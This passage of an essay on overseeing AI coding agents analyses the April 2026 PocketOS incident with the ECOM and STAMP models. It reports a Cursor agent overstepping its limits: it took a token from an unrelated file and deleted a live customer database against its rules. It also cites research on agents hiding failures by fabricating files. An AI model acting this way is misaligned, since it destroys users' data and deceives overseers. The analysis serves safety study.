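The developer can restart the agent instead of finishing its work herself. Suppose she would need 30 minutes to understand the 23 changed files and another 30 to complete the work. Alternatively, she could spend 7 minutes restoring the original code and correcting the cause of the failure, let the agent run again for 40, and review the result in 15. This takes about as long overall, but only 22 minutes of her time. Even if every new attempt took 22 minutes of her time, restarting would save her time on average as long as each attempt had less than about a 63 percent chance of failing.

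This advantage exists because an agent's work is easy to repeat. It is smaller if the person overseeing the agent would have to repeat many decisions she made during the first run, or if she doesn't know why that run failed.

Undoing the automation's work avoids the need for a takeover. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) list six ways to deal with inattentive supervisors, including a similar idea, which is to skip the levels of automation that depend on human supervision. Fewer than about 5 percent of the studies they surveyed suggested this, while around 70 percent or more suggested supporting the supervisor's thinking. The idea deserves more attention for software, where repeating the work often takes little effort.

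Checkpoints make it easier to undo work and to resume it. If the harness saves a version every time all the tests pass, the developer can go back to the last good version and lose only the work since then. If she decides to continue by hand, she has fewer unexplained changes to read. The harness can save these versions without prompting her for approval. But a version that passes the tests can still contain a wrong assumption, and reverting the code does not restore a database or a customer's booking.

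A handover report can supply some of the information missing from the files. For the login system, a useful one would list what the agent finished, what it tried without success, what it did not test, what it changed outside the project, and what stopped it. The reason it stopped matters most for deciding whether to resume or start again. If a settings file was missing, the developer can supply it and rerun the agent, but if the two login systems store passwords in incompatible ways, another run will probably fail too.

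Agents sometimes leave this item out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. If a report doesn't mention that the settings file is missing, the developer is much like the crew of Flight 447, who had a list of consequences without the cause.

The harness can reduce this risk by automatically adding every failed command to the report. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions, and giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether they report the failure. A list of failed commands would still miss an obstacle that the agent worked around, for example by inventing replacement settings. The agent would then be hiding a fault by compensating for it, as other automation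 can.

Practice takes the most time, but neither a pause nor a report can replace it. A developer who does not understand password storage will not learn it from a list of failed commands. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is unacceptable. Writing some code without an agent would maintain developers' basic skill, but taking over also requires reading unfamiliar, partly broken work. A team could practise this by giving one member an agent's abandoned branch containing a fault that only a colleague knows about.

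The same exercise could test the other remedies. Researchers could stop agents halfway through a set of tasks and give some developers only the changed files, others a checkpoint, and others a handover report. They could measure how long the developers took to finish and how many faults they left. Another group could start again from the original code, to show when resuming the agent's work is worth the effort.

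## The PocketOS database deletion analysed with two control models

Restarting an agent loses little if its changes are only on a separate copy of the code. But in April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted live customer data, and the newest backup the company could find was three months old.

### One request to delete a volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. The fullest account of the incident comes from its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. In Crane's telling, it went as follows:

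1. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not work.
3. It found an access token, a key that lets a program use another company's service, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
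4. It used the token to send a single request to Railway, the company hosting PocketOS's data. The request was to delete a volume, which is a unit of storage.
5. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers use, and the attached backups disappeared with it.

Crane puts the deletion at nine seconds but does not specify whether that includes the search for the token.

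The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane, who published an account of it on Saturday 25 April, wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon" and called 23 April the day before the deletion. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give the 24th. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies the 25th, the day Crane published the account.

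On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. The 30 hours in the headlines are the time between the deletion and Crane's post, not the length of the outage.

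On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Most of the delay therefore came before the repair began. The reason is unclear, because Crane's first post already quotes a reply from Cooper, but Crane later said Cooper stepped in the moment he found out.

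*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, contradicts Crane on two points. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed the backups, but Abdelwahab explains that it had made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane also wrote that every Railway token has full powers. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, although Railway's set-up process did not make this option obvious. These limits restrict where a token works, but Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do, for example by allowing changes to domains but no deletions. Abdelwahab describes permissions this detailed only for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf.

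### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In a reply that many news reports called a confession, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model asked to explain itself generates a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and that explanation may not match whatever produced the earlier command. If Crane asked in a new session, the model had even less information to work from.

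ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* draws on an interview in which Crane shared a screen. It warns readers to rely on session logs instead of such explanations, yet it treats the confession as proof that the model understood its rules. ServiceNow sells software for governing agents, so it has an interest in its conclusion that everything around the model failed, but not the model itself.

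The reply is still useful where it quotes text that readers can check. One rule it quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Read literally, this rule did not apply, because git is a version-control tool and the agent deleted the volume with a web request. The project's own rules file, which Crane showed to ServiceNow's writer, apparently banned destructive commands more generally.

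### Which layer chose the deletion?

Neither Crane nor Railway uses ECOM, so the division into layers is an interpretation.

| Layer | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | PocketOS gave the agent a task in staging, with standing rules against guessing and destructive commands | A known rule against using keys from unrelated files |
| Monitoring | After the mismatch, the agent's new plan was to delete a volume | A report to a person that the plan had changed |
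| Regulating | The agent looked for a token and chose the request | A barrier between the staging task and the keys to production |
| Tracking | The agent sent the request, and Railway carried it out | A confirmation, or a way to undo the deletion |

The choice to delete fits best in monitoring, because nobody had requested a deletion and deleting replaced the original way of doing the task. An analyst who sees it as one step in repairing the login could put it in regulating. Either way, the layers below competently carried out a bad plan, as they did when Summer Yue's agent deleted her email. Yue's agent had probably lost her instruction from its record. Nobody has reported that the PocketOS agent lost its rules, so it probably had them in its prompt and deleted the volume anyway.

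The best time to involve a person was when the login failed. No data was at risk yet, and a developer could have supplied the right key in a minute or two. The agent received the error message but did not ask the developer about it.

A permission prompt just before the deletion would have been harder to judge. The command contained a web address, the token and a volume identifier beginning "3d2c42fb", none of which showed whether the data was live or test data. It also contained the word "volumeDelete", which might have made an attentive developer wonder why a routine task required deleting anything. Crane does not mention whether Cursor was set to run commands without approval. Once the request was sent, the tempo mismatch left no time to stop it.

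Slow feedback would have been enough if Railway had kept the deleted data for a while. Crane was contacting Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. Volumes deleted through Railway's web dashboard already stayed recoverable for 48 hours, so the same mistake made there would have caused a short outage.

### How STAMP explains an accident

STAMP, an accident model by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when a system fails to enforce a safety constraint, such as "no single request may permanently destroy live customer data". A system can be unsafe even when every part works as designed. Railway's programming interface (API), which receives requests from other software, did what its documentation described.

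In the model, a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, its picture of the process's state. When that picture is wrong, a reasonable action can be dangerous, as when the Asiana pilot raised the nose believing that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. Controllers form a hierarchy in which each level constrains the one below, from the machine up to managers, companies and regulators.

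System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this model to find hazards before an accident. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, searches it for unsafe control actions, and works out how each could happen. A companion method is designed for investigating accidents, but STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action also apply to past events.

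| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from PocketOS |
|---|---|
| A controller does not take an action that safety requires | Nobody holds the request back until a person has approved it |
| A controller takes an action that creates a hazard | The agent requests the deletion of the live volume |
| An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Railway deletes the data before its owner has had time to object |
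| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The token stays valid after the work on domains that it was made for |

The last row would be easy to miss in a step-by-step account of that Friday, because creating the token was harmless at the time. The token became dangerous because it gave access to everything in the account and did not expire.

### The control structure around the agent

PocketOS's volumes are at the bottom of the structure, and Railway's API controls them directly. The API accepts requests from anyone with a valid token, and Railway decides what tokens permit and how deletion works. The agent is one of the controllers that send requests to the API. Cursor constrains the agent through its standing instructions and the harness, which determines which commands wait for approval. PocketOS's developers constrain it through the task, the project rules, Cursor's settings and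 the files they let it read. Anthropic influences the agent less directly, by training the model, which affects how an agent behaves when it meets an obstacle.

This control structure is less hierarchical than the one around an airliner, where one regulator has authority over both the manufacturer and the airline. Railway, Cursor and Anthropic are separate companies, and none of them could give orders to the others. In their accounts, Crane and Railway mention no regulator with a rule about deletion.

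| Controller | What it apparently assumed | Missing constraint |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The token could only manage domains | Agents cannot read keys to production |
| Cursor | Written rules and its own guardrails would stop destructive commands | Requests that could destroy live data wait for a person |
| Railway | Anyone with a valid token means what they request | Every deletion stays reversible for a time |
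| Anthropic | Not known | The model stops and reports when its access fails |

The evidence for these assumptions is uneven. The evidence for PocketOS's assumption comes from Crane, who wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. For Railway's, it comes from Abdelwahab, who describes an API that was built for deployment scripts and simply runs any authenticated request. Cursor's assumption is inferred from marketing and documentation that Crane quotes. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either Cursor or Anthropic.

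Railway may also have been wrong about what its tests covered. Cooper's first reply to Crane said "We have evals for this". Abdelwahab describes automated tests of the Railway Agent, an assistant that the company built into its dashboard. Cooper may have meant those tests, which could show how Railway's agent behaves but could not constrain another company's agent.

The missing delay was a known property of Railway's API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, quoted the documentation, and explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway had therefore enforced the constraint for people using the dashboard but not for software using the API.

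Within days, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would also stay recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that the backups now have a delay too. Customers can rely on this delay much more than on the kind of rescue PocketOS received. When shkumbin later asked Railway to restore lost data (*Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*), Railway answered that it does not recover data lost to "user-initiated actions".

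### Where should the constraint go?

Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. An agent can type a name, so that confirmation would not work. Approval by text message or email would work, provided the agent cannot read the developer's messages.

O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* objects that APIs exist for automation, and that customers who want a person to confirm deletions have to build that step themselves. It recommends tokens that expire and permit less, and a sandbox that limits which files the agent can see. It concedes that a narrow token would not have been enough here, because the agent went looking for one that permitted more. It also mentions a recent second-hand account of the same behaviour at a client.

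A constraint works best at a point that every route to the loss passes through. The agent could get around its rules by ignoring them, and around a weak token by finding a stronger one. It could also have bypassed Railway's server for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens for projects that the user selects. Abdelwahab's claim that this server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue holds only for an agent that keeps to the server. Every deletion of a volume through the API passes through Railway's deletion code, so a delay there covers agents, scripts and developers. The delay also leaves automation intact, which answers O'Reilly's objection. It doesn't stop an agent from overwriting the records inside a database or sending them to a stranger, so the sandbox and the narrow tokens are still worth having.

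### Hazard analysis of AI agents in 2025 and 2026

A team might have found these gaps beforehand with STPA, which researchers have begun to try on AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) searched for unsafe control actions in a published sketch of a safety case arguing that developers could keep an untrustworthy agent under control. Mylius then traced how a selection of these actions could arise, and concluded that the method can reveal causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

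*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to write rules that software can enforce. The analyst identifies hazards in an agent's workflow, derives safety requirements, and turns them into limits on where data may flow and in what order the agent may call its tools. At PocketOS, one such limit might have blocked any deletion request that used a key found outside the task's files. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, such a limit works even if the model doesn't follow it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the 2026 analysis that warned about delayed control actions, belongs to the same line of work.

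These are demonstrations on paper or on small examples, and none of them shows that teams using STPA have fewer accidents with agents. An analyst can also examine only the controllers and routes that are in the diagram. A PocketOS developer drawing the diagram in March would probably have shown the token as a key to domain settings, because the company believed it was one. The analysis would have helped only if somebody had checked what the token could actually do.

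### What each model finds

ECOM sorts the activities within a joint system by goal and time horizon, while STAMP sorts controllers by authority, so the two models divide the events of the same Friday afternoon differently.

| Question | ECOM | STAMP |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong with the deletion? | The agent changed its plan without telling anyone | Several controllers failed to enforce a constraint |
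| Why did the login failure matter? | It was the disturbance that led to a new plan | Its feedback reached the agent but no person |
| What was the token? | A means that the task did not require | Authority that was too broad and lasted too long |
| What about the missing delay in the API? | It removed the chance to correct the error afterwards | Railway enforced a constraint on one route and not on another |
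| Which remedy stands out? | The agent asks before it changes its plan | Deletion is reversible on every route |

ECOM shows more clearly than STAMP where a supervisor's attention would have been useful. A developer can't read every command, but a change from "finish this task" to "delete a volume" is rare and belongs to a slower loop, and the agent can wait for the developer's answer before making it. STAMP's diagram has a line from the developer to the agent, but the analyst would have to add the distinction between a question about the plan and a question about a single command.

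STAMP shows decisions made long before the session. An ECOM analyst could include Railway in the joint system and would then find somebody there setting goals and limits. But the layers would not show that only Railway could delay deletions, or that Cursor could not make it do so. A STAMP analyst would have to ask who held those powers as soon as they drew the control structure.

To combine the models, an analyst can draw the controllers, then identify which loops each one runs and how fast. The agent completed its harmful action in seconds. The developers' loop of setting a task and reviewing it probably took minutes or hours. Railway's loop for revising its limits was slower. Railway had not changed the API in the 11 days after the forum customer lost a volume, but it did so within about a week of the PocketOS deletion. Publicity may have sped up the change, although Cooper said the platform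 improvements under discussion with Crane were already in development. A limit that takes a company days or weeks to revise has to be in place before an agent that can do damage in seconds starts work.

The two traditions have been combined before. *Teaming with industrial cobots* (Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues, 2021) treats a person and a robot sharing a workspace as a joint cognitive system. It applies three methods to one demonstration case, including STAMP and Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which traces how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine. It reports that each method added something to conventional robot safety, which concentrates on speed, force and physical separation. The study tested whether the methods were feasible, so it does not show that using several prevents more accidents than using one well.

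### Leveson against Hollnagel

Hollnagel and Leveson, who created the two models, differ more in their views than the models do. Hollnagel's 2014 book on safety management contrasts Safety-I, which aims to ensure that as little as possible goes wrong, with Safety-II, which aims to ensure that as much as possible goes right. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) attacks this contrast at length. Of Hollnagel's work, it discusses only his two books on Safety-II, not COCOM or ECOM.

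Her main complaint is that Safety-I is a "strawman". She writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she has not come across an industry that works as Hollnagel describes, and that he attributes foolish beliefs to engineers without examples or citations. For instance, he suggests they assume designers can foresee everything that might go wrong, whereas engineers routinely talk about "unknown unknowns". She also accuses him of confusing workplace safety with the safety of engineered products, which have different histories and methods.

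She calls Safety-II itself "a giant step backward". In her view, resilience and flexibility are good goals, but engineers have to build them into the whole system, while Hollnagel focuses almost entirely on how operators behave. She fears that Safety-II will lead companies to take money and attention away from methods that work.

In the book Leveson criticises, Hollnagel recommends keeping the existing practices and adding the study of what goes right, as she reports with some frustration. This weakens her charge that he would discard good methods, but it also makes his attack on those methods harder to justify. Hollnagel and Dekker's 2024 complaint about how experts regard people is about the discipline of human factors, so it does not provide the evidence about safety engineers that Leveson asked for.

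They also disagree about how safety affects productivity. Leveson quotes Hollnagel's claim that safety competes with productivity when it focuses on preventing bad outcomes, and answers that the most effective precautions increase productivity. In the oversight of agents, precautions that need a person's attention seem to fit Hollnagel's claim. Reading a hundred permission prompts a day, for example, takes time from a developer's other work. Precautions built into the system seem to fit Leveson's. A 48-hour delay before data disappears uses some storage but almost none of the developer's time, and it lets her give an agent more freedom.

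Leveson has the better argument about how to prevent the PocketOS deletion. The company's written rules relied on the good behaviour of whoever was operating the system and failed, whereas a constraint in Railway's API would have worked. The recovery fits Hollnagel's interests better. Crane pieced bookings together from payment records, and Railway's staff used copies or procedures that customers could not normally rely on. But the staff could restore the data only because engineers had arranged for backups to survive.

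Studying what goes right would also be useful before the next accident. An agent that works around a failed login will often finish the task, and its developer may never learn which key it used. An investigation that starts from deleted databases will miss these runs. A company could search the logs of its successful sessions for keys that agents took from unrelated files, and learn how often it had relied on luck to avoid damage.
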